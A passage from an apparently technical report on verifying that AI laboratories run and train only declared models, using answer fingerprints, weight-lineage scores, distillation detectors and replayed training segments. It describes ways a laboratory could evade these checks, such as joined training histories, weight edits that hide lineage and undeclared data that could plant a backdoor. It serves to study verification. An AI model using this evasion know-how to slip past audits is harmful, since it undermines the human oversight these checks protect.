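This rules out most of the methods above, since ordinary work doesn't include tied prompts or requests for random bits. API-TAIL suits real traffic because it needs only one answer to each ordinary prompt. So does the method in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, which is designed to avoid recognisable query patterns. It ranks each answer among others that the auditor generates locally. Mei and colleagues adapted this method to allow for legitimate differences in settings. With 100 local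 answers per prompt, it caught none of their 10% substitutions on short answers, though they were comparing it with a competing method of their own.

Committed records would also remove some of the false alarms. A complete record contains the seller's system prompt and temperature, which a customer has to guess, so the inspector can score each answer in its original context. API-TAIL has not been tested on a research laboratory's traffic. Its tests used conversation, code and mathematics prompts with answers of up to 400 tokens, whereas an AI agent doing research may produce many thousands of tokens in one session, many of them copied from files and program output.

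But once the inspector has the records and A's weights, it can usually do better than a fingerprint. DiFR checks almost every choice of token, and exact replay needs only 29 records for a 95% chance of catching a model that wrote 10% of them, whereas API-TAIL sometimes misses such a model with 200. The gap is wider when the secret model is rarely used. If it wrote 5,000 of 10 million daily answers, a sample of 200 would include any of them only about 10% of the time, and API-TAIL needs several untypical answers to raise an alarm. Fingerprints of real traffic are therefore most useful when the laboratory did not keep seeds or batch sizes, or for choosing which records to replay with little computation.

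### What a match and a mismatch justify

A mismatch alone justifies an investigation but not an accusation. Suppose a verifier runs 1,000 tests with an error rate of 7.3% in both directions, and another model is answering in 50 of them. The verifier catches about 46 of the 50 and wrongly flags about 69 of the other 950, so about six in ten alarms are false. Repeating the test reduces random errors but not errors with a systematic cause, such as different software. When Zhang and colleagues compared companies selling the same open model, they could tell 14 of 15 pairs of companies apart, and attributed this to differences in numerical formats and software. The sensible response to a mismatch is to replay some logged answers with the recorded settings.

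A match supports a narrower conclusion, which depends on how the verifier got the answers. If the verifier sent recognisable questions, a match shows little more than the laboratory's ability to run A when asked. If the verifier drew the answers from committed traffic, a match is evidence that no clearly different model generated a large share of them. It is only weak evidence against the use of a close relative of A or a rarely used model, and it cannot show that the model file is unchanged or that no second model is running outside the sampled traffic.

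## Can tests show that one model descends from another?

Suppose an inspector at the laboratory finds a large file whose hash matches nothing in the registry. The file could be an 8-bit copy of A that somebody forgot to register, a version of A with months of extra training, or a model not derived from A. The hash cannot show which. Tests of descent check for structure that a model inherits from its parent. Inspectors could also use them to identify a disguised copy of a banned model, or to check a laboratory's statement that one model is a fine-tune of another.

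### Why descendants resemble their parents

A model trained from scratch starts from random weights. Two such models can learn much the same things and still have weights that look unrelated, because many different sets of weights can encode the same knowledge. A descendant starts from its parent's trained weights, and further training usually changes them only slightly.

A common measure of closeness is cosine similarity. If a and b are two models' weights, written out as long lists of numbers, then

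cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

which is 1 if the lists point in the same direction and 0 if they are perpendicular. For unrelated lists of n numbers, the cosine is typically within about 1/√n of zero, or 0.00006 for a matrix with 16,384 rows and columns. If training adds a change r times as long as the original weights, in an unrelated direction, the descendant scores 1/√(1 + r²) against its parent. This is 0.995 for r = 0.1 and still 0.71 for r = 1.

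According to *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026), an earlier method, HuRef, established that ordinary fine-tuning barely changes the direction of a model's weights. Other early methods include REEF, which compares two models' activations on the same inputs, and Model Tree Heritage Recovery, which reconstructs whole family trees from the distances between models' weights.

Reordering the neurons scrambles the lists, so a good test uses features that reordering doesn't change. It also needs a baseline from unrelated models, because they can look alike on a badly chosen feature. In July 2025, according to Bin Adil and Aamir, an anonymous group reported a correlation of 0.927 between a layer-by-layer statistic of Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE and that of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. Huawei denied deriving its model from Alibaba's. Unrelated pairs in the group's analysis scored only about 0.3 to 0.7. But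 *Who Built This Model?* (Chen, Shang and Liu, 2026) tested a score of the same kind on 27 pairs of independently developed models, and five pairs scored above 0.927.

### A score that ignores the order of neurons

Most language models are a stack of blocks, each of which calculates a correction and adds it to its input. In the simplest kind of block, one matrix, W_in, feeds the hidden neurons and another, W_out, reads them. Thakur and Khoury (2026), in *Training Leaves Traces*, multiply the two:

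M = W_out W_in

The order of the neurons does not affect this product. The tiny network used earlier to explain reordering had incoming weights (2, 5) and outgoing weights (3, 4), so M = 3 × 2 + 4 × 5 = 26. With the neurons swapped, M = 4 × 5 + 3 × 2, which is also 26. Doubling a neuron's incoming weight and halving its outgoing weight also leaves M unchanged.

The full test goes as follows:

1. Calculate M for every block of both models.
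2. Remove the part of M that trained models of this type have in common. Training tends to build up a uniform diagonal in M whatever the data, so the method subtracts the average diagonal entry: R = M − (tr M / d) I, where tr M is the sum of the diagonal, d the number of rows and I the identity matrix.
3. Calculate the cosine similarity between each R in one model and each R in the other, and find the pairing of blocks with the highest total.
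4. Average over the paired blocks to get the lineage score.
5. Score some independently trained models against A in the same way, and call the suspect related only if it beats all of them.

The second step is important because a test that used only the shared diagonal had an AUC of 0.417, which is worse than guessing.

Thakur and Khoury trained small language models of about 30 million parameters on children's stories, then made descendants and students of each. The table gives the scores for the three original models they held back for testing.

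| Model compared with the original | Pairs | Mean score |
|---|---|---|
| Quantised to 8 or 6 bits | 6 | 0.999 |
| LoRA adapter merged in | 3 | 0.998 |
| Trained for one more pass over the data | 3 | 0.980 |
| Pruned, with 30–70% of weights removed | 9 | 0.937 |
| Distilled into fresh weights | 3 | 0.002 |
| Trained independently | 21 | 0.003 |

The lowest-scoring descendant got 0.855 and the highest-scoring non-descendant 0.004, so the test made no errors. It also worked on public models with 7 billion parameters. When compared with Meta's Llama 2, two fine-tuned versions scored 0.995 and 0.996, and Code Llama, which had long additional training on code, scored 0.336. Seven independently trained models of the same shape scored at most 0.0004.

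The formal guarantee is much weaker than these gaps suggest. If the verifier has n independent models for comparison, the method can certify a false-alarm rate no lower than 1/(n + 1). With seven models the limit is 12.5%, and reaching 1% would take 99 models. There may be no independently trained models that share a frontier laboratory's architecture. Based on the arithmetic of random lists, unrelated models would probably score near zero anyway, but a rival accused of cheating might not accept that argument in place of a measured baseline.

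The lineage score withstands some attempts at disguise but not others. Shuffling the neurons of fine-tuned models from four families changed the score by less than one part in ten million, but cut plain cosine similarity by over 93%. When Thakur and Khoury used an optimiser to alter a small network's weights specifically to hide the relationship, the score fell to the level of an unrelated model, and the network's loss rose by only 1.5%. Pushing the score reliably below that level raised the loss by 12%. An inspector should therefore not treat a low score as strong evidence that two models are unrelated if the laboratory may be determined to hide the link.

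### Spectral features

Chen and colleagues use a simpler feature, the overall size of each weight matrix, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. For each type of matrix, the sizes across a model's layers form a profile, so a model with 32 layers has 32 values in each profile. The score, named Trace, is the correlation between two models' profiles, averaged over the types of matrix. If the models have different numbers of layers, the method stretches the shorter profile to the length of the longer one.

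| Relationship | Pairs | Trace score |
|---|---|---|
| Independent origin | 27 | 0.03 to 0.62 |
| Same series, different sizes | 10 | 0.45 to 0.93 |
| Shared base model | 20 | 0.997 to 1.000 |

Trace separated the shared-base pairs from the same-series pairs perfectly. It was less accurate at distinguishing models of the same series from unrelated models, with an AUC of 0.850, and that signal looks fragile because adding slight random noise to the weights cut the score for two sizes of Gemma from 0.62 to 0.03. Every shared-base pair still scored 0.998 or above.

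Trace is close to 1 for almost any descendant, so Chen and colleagues add a second measure to estimate how far a descendant has moved from its ancestor. It measures how well the 256 strongest output directions of each matrix line up in the two models, based mainly on the worst-aligned ones. When the team fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, the alignment was 0.976 with 5,200 examples and 0.889 with 52,000. Meta's own instruction-tuned version scored 0.814.

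Compressing Qwen2.5-7B to 4 bits, with no training, lowered the alignment to 0.357. A verifier would therefore have to rule out compression, for example by repeating the declared conversion, before using the alignment to estimate the amount of extra training.

### Merged models

A merged model is roughly a weighted average of its parents, W ≈ αW₁ + (1 − α)W₂, and the same equation holds for any sample of weights taken from the same positions in all three models. The modelDNA tool uses this to work out what went into a merge. It reads 100 to 300 MB of a 15 GB model, always from the same positions, and finds the proportions that best reproduce the sample. In one test it recovered the published proportions of a merge to within 0.011.

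Parents with a common ancestor are so alike that a naive fit gives meaningless proportions. The tool avoids this by requiring the proportions to add up to one, which amounts to comparing how each parent differs from the ancestor. The parents usually differ from it in quite distinct ways.

In a separate test of 15 public models against eight candidate parents, the tool identified the right parent for all 13 models that had one on the list and raised no false alarms on the other 107 pairs. Bin Adil and Aamir consider a false accusation the worst error such a tool can make, so the tool gives no verdict when the evidence is middling.

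### Recognising relatives from their answers

If a laboratory lets the verifier query an unknown model but not see its weights, the verifier has to infer descent from the model's behaviour. *Stemma* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026) looks for inherited mistakes. The name comes from textual scholarship, where editors use shared variants to work out how manuscripts descend from one another. The method asks the suspected parent 3,000 multiple-choice questions, each with its options in four different orders. It keeps questions on which the parent picks the same wrong option in most orders and an unrelated model mostly does not. The best 40 make up the test, and the unknown model's score is the share of its 160 answers (40 questions in four orders) that match the parent's.

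Stemma identified 87.8% of related pairs among 56 public models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, at a false-alarm rate of 1%. When the suspect models ran with different system prompts and sampling settings, it identified 93.5%. At that false-alarm rate, an inspector who compared an unknown model with 100 unrelated registered ones would expect about one false match.

The experiments behind these figures also excluded developers who try to defeat the test by detecting its questions or changing the model's answers to them. Zhang, Safronov and Martin acknowledge that an opponent who knew the public question set could weaken detection, and suggest using privately written questions.

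A more basic difficulty is that models can behave alike without being related. Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *TokenPrint*, give models 250 unfinished sentences, such as "The capital of Burkina Faso is", and list the 20 most probable next tokens for each. The score is the number of tokens two lists share divided by the number of different tokens in both, so two lists with 10 tokens in common score 10/30, or 0.33. Wu and colleagues tried this on 32 models with up to 32 billion parameters:

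- Models trained on identical data, with no shared weights, averaged 0.48.
- Fine-tuned models and their parents averaged 0.39.
- Models with no documented relationship averaged 0.22.

Correcting for shared vocabulary narrows the gap between the top two groups, but the models with no shared weights still score slightly higher, at 0.35 against 0.33. Wu and colleagues also give a short proof that if inheriting weights and training separately on overlapping data can produce the same outputs, no score calculated from the outputs can distinguish the two.

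This is a serious problem inside a single laboratory, which probably trains most of its models on much of the same data, so a new model trained from scratch could look like A's descendant. TokenPrint is better at narrowing the list of possible parents than at identifying the right one. For five models with known parents, it placed the parent among the top two of 33 candidates every time, but ranked it first only once. Wu and colleagues report no tests against a developer who wants to hide the relationship.

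Most of these scores are also the same in both directions, so they cannot show which model came first. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) proposes a way to infer the direction of descent without access to the models' weights. Fine-tuning raises the probability a model gives to its training examples. The model's descendants should inherit that increase, but its ancestors would not have it.

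### Detecting distillation

Papers often use "distillation" to mean fine-tuning an existing model on a stronger model's answers. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, for example, is Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Math-7B fine-tuned on answers from DeepSeek's R1. Chen and colleagues gave it a Trace score of 0.999 against the Alibaba model, because it inherited that model's weights. A successor distilled from A but trained from fresh weights would have no such parent, and a weight test should score it near zero against A, as it did the small students in Thakur and Khoury's experiment. But those students imitated their teacher only weakly. They agreed with its top choice of next token 79% of the time, 1.4 percentage points more than independently trained models did.

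Detectors of distillation look for the teacher's influence in what the student has learned. Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, compare the suspect with an earlier checkpoint of the same model. For each answer by a possible teacher, they calculate

score = ℓ_earlier − ℓ_suspect

where ℓ is the average surprise per token. If A's answers have an average surprise of 1.2 for the earlier checkpoint and 0.7 for the suspect, A scores 0.5. The candidate with the highest average score is the likeliest teacher.

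In controlled tests on 19 students, this method picked the right teacher out of four candidates every time. Without the earlier checkpoint, likelihood alone identified one of the three true teachers about as often as chance and never identified the other two. Comparing against the earlier checkpoint matters because models already have so much in common. Wu and colleagues compared models' first-word answers with those of DeepSeek-V3, which they treated as the teacher. A Llama-based student agreed 79% of the time, compared with 69% for a Llama model without the distillation, but Qwen3-14B, which was not one of the distilled students, agreed 86% of the time.

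An inspector may not be able to get the earlier checkpoint. A laboratory hiding a successor would be unlikely to share its training history, and if A's answers were in the data from the start, no checkpoint predates them. The 19 students were also small existing models that learned from a single teacher in one final stage. A real successor would probably mix A's answers with human text and the outputs of other models. Rawat and colleagues leave that case to future work.

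Watermarking A could make its students easier to find. A watermark biases a model's choice of words in a secret pattern, and a student may pick up traces of it. *Watermark Basins* (2026) reports a test on students from 24 architectures with up to 8.2 billion parameters. The test detected 45% of the students at a significance threshold of one in 1,000, while a baseline method detected 1.3%. An agreement could require a watermark on all of A's output. The laboratory would control the software that adds the watermark, but re-computing A's logged answers should reveal whether it was missing.

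Two other approaches examine the student's internals. *Knowledge Distillation Detection for Open-weights Models* (2025) uses the student's weights and doesn't need the teacher's weights or the training data. *Leave It to the Experts* (2025) examines how mixture-of-experts models route tokens, a pattern that can pass from teacher to student.

### What would a result mean for A?

An inspector who has both sets of weights should be able to recognise an ordinary descendant of A. The inspector would still have to establish which came first, since the unknown file might be an old checkpoint from which the laboratory made A. If the laboratory committed all of A's checkpoints as it made them, a genuine ancestor would appear among them. A LoRA adapter stored separately is harder to link to A, because it contains no copy of A's weights to compare.

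A descendant can be harmful even if its score is high. Llama 2's chat version scored 0.995 against the base model, although fine-tuning had turned a text predictor into an assistant. A waiting period should therefore apply to a descendant whatever its score, unless trusted equipment confirms that the file is only a converted copy.

A low weight score and a positive result from a distillation detector would together suggest that a successor was distilled from A. This could matter if the agreement restricts training on AI-written data. A negative result from the detector would be much weaker evidence that the successor was not distilled from A, because researchers have mostly tested these detectors on simple cases.

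An unrelated new model, a distilled successor, and a descendant of some other model would all give low scores against A. Low scores show only that the tests detected no kinship with the models in the comparison. They don't show that the laboratory was entitled to run the file, and the missing registry entry is still the evidence of a violation.

### After heavy reinforcement learning or long training

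Laboratories now train models extensively after the first stage, often with reinforcement learning, which reinforces a model's high-scoring attempts at tasks. The evidence so far suggests that tests can still detect descent after such training. Chen and colleagues tested a reinforcement-learning version of Qwen3-14B, which had a Trace score of 0.997 against its base. Two supervised fine-tunes of the same base scored 0.999. These training runs were small compared with what a frontier laboratory could do, and nobody has published measurements of how the scores fall as reinforcement learning continues.

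Long continued training is a harder test. Code Llama scored only 0.336, which is still more than 800 times the highest score of an unrelated model, but this is a single example. Much longer training could weaken the signal further, partly because training software commonly shrinks every weight slightly at each step. If the shrinkage is 0.003% a step, about 5% of the original values remain after 100,000 steps, plus whatever the new training adds. A cosine of 0.05 would still be far above the background of 0.0004, though this rough calculation ignores how the new training interacts with the old weights.

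A change of architecture may be a bigger obstacle to these tests than scale. The shared-base pairs in Chen's study stop at 14 billion parameters, far below the size of A, but larger matrices should make chance resemblance even rarer. Thakur and Khoury's method can compare only models with the same depth and width, and modelDNA does not break down merges that change the number of layers. If a laboratory used A's layers to build a larger model, neither method could give a full answer. Frontier laboratories could settle some of these questions without revealing any weights by scoring their own saved checkpoints against one another and publishing the results.

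## Can a training history be checked by re-running parts of it?

Tests of descent can show that a file came from A, but not what data the laboratory used to turn A into that file. To check the training claim, that the laboratory made the model with the data and settings it declared, the verifier needs the laboratory's records of the training run and a way to tell real records from invented ones. The obvious way is to repeat part of the training and see whether it produces the same weights.

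### Re-running segments between checkpoints

Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, designed such a check for two commercial problems. The owner of a stolen model might need to prove that they trained it, and a company that pays others to do part of its training might want to know that they did the work. The prover, who trains the model, saves checkpoints during training and a list of the data used at each step. A verifier loads one checkpoint, repeats the training up to the next one and compares the result with the saved copy. The verifier re-runs only some of the segments to reduce the computation needed.

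The scheme relies on it being hard to work backwards from finished weights to a plausible training history. Jia and colleagues argued that this takes at least as much computation as training forwards. Later work, including *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022), showed that forgers could fool the original scheme.

The scheme was also designed only to stop forgers who want to spend less than the original training cost, which would exclude a laboratory hiding a successor model.

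### What a proof of training data requires

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, set a stricter goal, which they call proof of training data. The prover hands over a training transcript, which contains the data and its order, the code and settings, and the checkpoints W₀, W₁ and so on up to the final weights. A valid protocol has to meet two conditions:

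- The verifier accepts an honest transcript with probability at least 1 − δ₁.
- The verifier rejects a transcript that declares the wrong data with probability at least 1 − δ₂, whatever method the forger used, as long as the forgery was computationally feasible.

Both δ₁ and δ₂ must be far below one half.

Choi and colleagues divide the task into faithfulness and uniqueness. Faithfulness means that the verifier can detect checkpoints that training on the declared data could not have produced. Uniqueness means that the prover cannot find a second dataset that would produce the same final weights through genuine training. Uniqueness requires a rule about starting weights, because without one a forger could declare the finished weights as the starting point and claim that almost no training followed.

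Repeating every training run in full would be far too expensive, because a government would need as much computing power for audits as all AI developers combined. Choi and colleagues therefore propose checking every segment of a training run with tests that need little computing power, and re-running only a few segments. They do not claim to have proved that this combination is secure.

### Measuring the re-training error

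Because of rounding, a re-run on ordinary hardware ends at slightly different weights, so the verifier has to allow for some difference. If the saved checkpoints at the two ends of a segment are Wᵢ₋₁ and Wᵢ, and the re-run ends at Ŵᵢ, the error is

error = |Ŵᵢ − Wᵢ| / ½(|Ŵᵢ − Wᵢ₋₁| + |Wᵢ − Wᵢ₋₁|)

where the bars stand for the distance between two sets of weights. The bottom line is the average distance that the two runs travelled. If both moved the weights by 10 units and ended 0.2 apart, the error is 0.02. If the forger invented the second checkpoint and the re-run heads off at a right angle to it, the two end about 14.1 apart and the error is 1.41. The verifier sets the threshold by re-running some honest segments several times to see how much they vary.

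### Testing what a checkpoint has memorised

The cheap tests rely on a side effect of training. A model predicts text that it has just trained on slightly better than similar text it has never seen, and this advantage fades as training moves on to other data. For a piece of data d and a checkpoint W, Choi and colleagues define the memorisation score as

M(d, W) = (average loss on held-out data) − (loss on d)

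and the jump at checkpoint i as

Δ(d, i) = M(d, Wᵢ) − M(d, Wᵢ₋₁)

Suppose the held-out loss is 3.20 at both checkpoints, while the loss on d falls from 3.20 at the first to 3.12 at the second. The score then jumps from 0 to 0.08. If the laboratory really used d in segment i, the score should jump at the second checkpoint and then slowly decline.

The result for a single piece of text is too noisy to prove much, so the verifier tests many. It might take 100 pieces from the data declared for one segment and count how many jump by more than the median for the training data as a whole. If the laboratory had made up the order of the data, about 50 would, and the count would reach 70 or more only about four times in 100,000.

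The same jumps give an upper limit on how much of the declared data the laboratory secretly skipped. Skipped pieces behave like held-out ones, so about 10% of them should fall in the lowest tenth of held-out jumps, while pieces the laboratory trained on rarely fall that low. If 2% of a segment's declared data falls in that range, the laboratory skipped at most about 20% of the segment's data (2% divided by 10%). The true figure may be zero, so a high limit is only a reason to re-run the segment.

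### Deriving the seed from the data

These tests address faithfulness. For uniqueness, Choi and colleagues had to block two known kinds of forgery. A forger can pick supposedly random starting weights that are close to the desired final weights, or craft or reorder the data so that each training step pushes the weights in a chosen direction.

Their remedy is to take away the prover's freedom to choose the starting weights and the order of the data. The prover hashes every piece of data and computes a seed

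s = H(H(d₁) | H(d₂) | … | H(dₙ) | r)

where r is a 32-bit number that the prover picks, which allows several experiments on the same data. Public random-number generators then turn s into the starting weights and the data order. The last pieces in that order are set aside as the held-out data.

Changing one bit of one document changes the seed, which changes the starting weights and the order of the documents. To craft a document that pushes the weights in a given direction, a forger needs to know the weights when training reaches that document. But those weights depend on the seed, which depends on the finished document. Choi and colleagues argue only informally that searching for a seed that leads to chosen final weights is infeasible. Their argument fails for some very simple models, which reach the same weights from any starting point.

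### Which false histories were caught?

Choi and colleagues trained a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters for 18,000 steps, saving a checkpoint every 1,000 steps. The run used about 8.8 billion tokens of web text, slightly less than one pass over the dataset. On average, the model's memorisation of each segment's data peaked at the checkpoint saved right after that segment, a pattern the method depends on. The researchers then simulated four kinds of false training history.

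| False history | Memorisation tests | Size of weight changes | Re-running the segment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two runs joined together | Detect it | Large jump at the join | Available to confirm |
| Two runs joined, with invented checkpoints in between | Detect it | Jump broken into small steps | Available to confirm |
| Undeclared data added | Miss it | Spike if confined to one segment | Detects it |
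| Declared data skipped | Detect it, even at 5% skipped | Not the main evidence | Available to confirm |

The joined runs most closely match the case of a hidden successor. Suppose a laboratory trains a successor on the answers of a stronger, undeclared model and later wants to register the successor with a harmless history. It could present the early checkpoints of a clean run followed by the late checkpoints of the secret one. The record would then omit everything the secret run learned before the join.

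In the experiment, the switch came after the ninth checkpoint. The weights moved abnormally far in a single segment, and the later checkpoints showed no trace of the data from before the switch, whereas a model trained as declared forgets old data gradually. Inserting averages of the two runs' weights hid the large jump and kept the held-out loss smooth, but the averaged checkpoints had not been trained on any data, so they lacked the usual peak. Testing 1% of the data was enough to show this. A forger could create the peak by fine-tuning each invented checkpoint on the declared data, but Choi and colleagues expect that this would move the weights noticeably further.

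Undeclared data is harder to detect because the verifier cannot test for memorisation of documents it has never seen. When the team added 50% more web text to one segment, or 5% of code from GitHub, the memorisation test showed nothing unusual. The weights did move further than in neighbouring segments, and re-running the segment exposed the difference. A laboratory could keep the movement normal by skipping some declared data to make room for the secret data, but the test for skipped data is meant to catch this. If the laboratory added data to every segment, none would stand out, so the protocol also re-runs a few segments at random.

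The team also tested for the memorisation effect in Pythia, a family of open models whose developer, EleutherAI, published the checkpoints and the exact data order. In the 70-million-parameter version, the effect was faint near the end of training, when each step changes the weights less, but in the billion-parameter version it was still clear at the last few checkpoints. The trend is encouraging for large models, although A is about 400 times the size of the largest model tested.

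### Cost and gaps

The new tests add 1.3% to the compute used for training. For each segment, the verifier calculates the loss on 1% of the data at two checkpoints, plus two comparison samples of the same size. Together, these require running the model on 4% of the data. Calculating a loss takes about a third as much compute as a training step, so the total is 4% ÷ 3. Re-running one of GPT-2's 18 segments would add another 5.6%.

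Choi and colleagues name several things that the protocol cannot do:

- It misses small additions of data, so it cannot find a few copyrighted books or the handful of examples needed to plant a backdoor, meaning a hidden trigger for bad behaviour.
- It misses small direct edits to the weights, which could also plant a backdoor.
- A forger might disguise large changes with false settings, such as a temporarily lower learning rate than the declared one. Nobody has established whether this would work without harming the model.
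- It does not cover reinforcement learning, because the model generates its training data as it goes and nobody can hash that data in advance.

The last gap matters most for an agreement about automated research, which would need different records for reinforcement learning. If data merely arrives in instalments, the prover can compute a new seed for each instalment.

The protocol also checks only models that the laboratory discloses. Choi and colleagues compare it to inspecting missile launchers under the New START treaty, rather than to monitoring uranium enrichment, which might reveal a secret programme.

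### How many segments must the verifier re-run?

Suppose a history has 200 segments, of which five are false, and the verifier re-runs 10 at random. The verifier misses all five only if every one of them is among the 190 left alone. The chance of that is

190/200 × 189/199 × 188/198 × 187/197 × 186/196 = 0.77

so the verifier catches the forgery 23% of the time. (The simpler formula for sampling logged answers assumes far more records than checks, which is not true here.) Reaching 90% takes 74 re-runs, or more than a third of the original training.

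| False segments out of 200 | Chance of detection with 10 re-runs | Re-runs needed for a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 180 |
| 5 | 23% | 74 |
| 10 | 41% | 41 |

Random re-runs are therefore a poor way to detect joined histories, where only one segment may be false. The verifier can compensate by applying the tests that need little compute to every segment and re-running any segment that looks odd.

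*REPLAYAUDIT* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) measured how much such targeting saves. The system is for customers who pay a company to fine-tune a model. As with logged answers, the company commits to its records before the auditor selects the steps to check. The auditor ranks the steps by how unusual their reported changes in loss and weights are. In the experiments, 80% of the checks went to the top 15% of steps and the rest were spread at random.

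The results depended on how the company cheated. In 200-step runs on a model with 7 billion parameters, five steps with four times the declared learning rate stood out well. The targeted method needed 19 checks for a 90% chance of selecting at least one of them, while random selection needed 74. Skipped updates stood out much less, and in two of three runs the targeted method needed 92 checks, more than random selection. In timed audits of a 1.5-billion-parameter model, targeting cut the auditor's time by 49% and 67% for two cases of altered learning rates but raised it by 38% for skipped updates.

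Xia and colleagues set the number of checks knowing which steps they had altered, but a real auditor would not know this. The ranking also relies on figures that the company reports about itself. A company can smooth those figures, though re-running the step would expose the false report. The memorisation tests seem a better guide for choosing segments because the verifier calculates the scores itself from the checkpoints.

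### Tolerating the rounding or removing it

Any tolerance for rounding gives a forger some room, and longer segments give more. Su, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *OVIG*, tried to tighten the tolerance by comparing gradients, the slopes that determine each training step, instead of weights. The verifier re-runs a segment, then calculates the gradient on the same batch of data at both the saved end point and its own. It compares the spread of differences between the two gradients with a limit measured beforehand from honest re-runs on ten types of graphics chip. The team tripled this limit as a safety margin for the attack tests.

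The method caught every attempt at four shortcuts: leaving out a tenth of each batch, reusing an old gradient, calculating at lower precision and altering the input data. The team also tested an attacker who knows the limit and stays just inside it. They tried to train Qwen3-4B to prefer the runner-up token in 100 predictions where the right token had barely beaten it. Without a check, the attack flipped 86% of the predictions. Within OVIG's limit, the attack flipped none, even with segments of 2,000 steps. A check on the distance between weights, as in proof-of-learning, also stopped the attack when the verifier examined single steps, but with 2,000-step segments the attack succeeded every time.

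A version of Choi's memorisation test did not hinder the attack, and 86% of the predictions still flipped. The comparison left out the re-running that the full protocol includes, but the result fits the stated weakness against small changes.

Long segments save storage. For a run of a million steps that trained 25 million of the model's parameters, Su and colleagues calculated that saving evidence every 2,000 steps would take 46 GiB, while saving it at every step would take 91 TiB. Re-running 5% of the segments would bring the total overhead to 14.3% of the training cost. But if 25 of 500 segments are re-run, the chance of catching at least one of five false segments is again only 23%. OVIG compensates by requiring the company to put down a deposit that it loses if caught. A committee with an honest majority decides, but two rival states would struggle to agree on such a committee.

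The alternative is to make re-runs match exactly. Xia and colleagues fixed the order of the chips' calculations, and all 2,100 steps that they re-ran, on models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, matched to the last bit. This required the same type of chip and the same software. Fixing the order and keeping the records made training the 7-billion-parameter model 13% to 50% slower, depending on the length of the texts. To continue a run exactly, the auditor also needed the complete state of the training software at each checkpoint, which includes the optimiser's running averages, the position in the data and the state of the random-number generator as well as the weights.

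In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) went further and made training reproducible across different kinds of hardware. They trained a model with 1.6 billion parameters on 400 billion tokens, using 48 H100 chips for about a month. Anyone can replay a training step on a single ordinary processor, Nvidia chip or Apple chip, and should get the same bits. To make this possible, they fixed the order of every sum, including sums across chips, and made every chip round tiny numbers to zero because Apple's chips do. They also made the data order independent of the number of machines, so that one computer can do the whole cluster's work for a step piece by piece.

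An exact replay catches even one undeclared document, whereas the method of Choi and colleagues can miss small additions. But a replay checks only the steps that somebody re-runs. Donaghy and colleagues hope that many volunteers will each check a few steps and together cover the whole run, which suits a public model but not a laboratory's secret one. Training also took about five times as long as with ordinary optimised software. A frontier laboratory would surely resist that, so an agreement would do better to have the verifier use the same chips as the prover, which slows training less.

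### Recording every step as it happens

Saving a full checkpoint at every step is impractical for a large model, but without one a forger can hide changes between checkpoints. In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma replace most of the checkpoints with the small geometric sketches that could also help link related models. Each step goes as follows:

1. The software records a sketch of the current weights, a hash of the optimiser's state and a hash of the batch of data.
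2. The training step runs, and the software records the new sketch and hash.
3. A random draw, which depends on everything recorded so far, decides whether to check the step. In the experiments this happened 1% of the time.
4. If the draw selects the step, the software restores the earlier state, repeats the step on the same chips and compares the results.
5. The software signs the record and links it to the previous one, so that nobody can later remove or replace a step unnoticed.

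Checking immediately means the laboratory has to keep the old state only briefly. The sketch also makes small edits between steps hard to hide. It reduces each row of a weight matrix to a shorter list of l numbers. A change that leaves this list the same must alter at least l + 1 weights in that row, so a spot check of individual weights is more likely to find it.

In tests on models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters, the system made training take at most 1.19 times as long and use at most 1.11 times as much memory when two chips shared the work. In tests on a smaller model, it detected added, skipped and substituted data at the rates theory predicted, whereas Choi's memorisation test could not reliably detect additions. If a verifier checks 1% of steps, it has about a 95% chance of catching a forger who altered 300 steps, but only about a 10% chance of catching one who altered 10.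 The hashes of the data also let a verifier check whether a given passage was in the declared batches.

All of this depends on the program that does the recording, which Liu and Sharma call the attestor. It runs on the laboratory's own machine, and its code is scrambled to disguise how it works. They assume that the laboratory cannot forge its behaviour, copy its code to use elsewhere or modify it undetected. As a limited test, they asked an AI agent, Kimi K3, to produce a false certificate, but it had not succeeded after eight hours. This gives little assurance that the attestor would withstand a state's engineers, who could spend months on the task with full control of the hardware. The design allows for a cryptographic proof that the attestor ran correctly, but the fast version relies on the scrambled code.

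The certificate also does not prove where the starting weights came from. Liu and Sharma allowed any starting weights so that the system would work for fine-tuning, and they expect the verifier to inspect them. A laboratory could therefore start a properly recorded run from the weights of a secret successor, which is a joined history with the join at step zero. For a model trained from scratch, Choi's data-derived seed would prevent this. For a fine-tune, the agreement could require the starting weights to match a registered checkpoint whose history the verifier has checked.

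### Could this work for a frontier model?

The largest model trained in full in these experiments had 1.6 billion parameters, and the test on a 14-billion-parameter model trained only an adapter. Model A has 405 billion parameters. If the optimiser keeps two running averages per weight at four bytes each, a resumable checkpoint of A takes about 4 TB, five times as much as the weights alone. A laboratory that can afford to train A can probably afford to store a thousand such checkpoints.

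Computing power is the greater difficulty. Suppose A took 60 days to train on 16,000 chips, with a thousand checkpoints. Re-running one segment would take the whole cluster 86 minutes, or an isolated room with 160 chips six days. The verifier could manage a few dozen such re-runs a year, which is far too few to find a handful of false segments by random sampling. It would have to rely mainly on the tests that need less computation. At 1.3% of the training compute, even those would occupy the 160 chips for 78 days.

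Choi and colleagues suggest a way to shrink the re-runs. The verifier picks a suspicious segment and has the laboratory repeat it on its own cluster, saving checkpoints much more often. The new run should end near the original checkpoint, and the verifier then applies the same tests to the smaller pieces. If the laboratory saves 100 checkpoints within the segment, the 160 chips can re-run each piece in less than an hour and a half. Nobody has reported trying this on a large model. Each request would also interrupt the laboratory's work for 86 minutes, so the two sides would need to agree on how often the verifier may ask.

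## Can these checks be made without revealing the model or its data?

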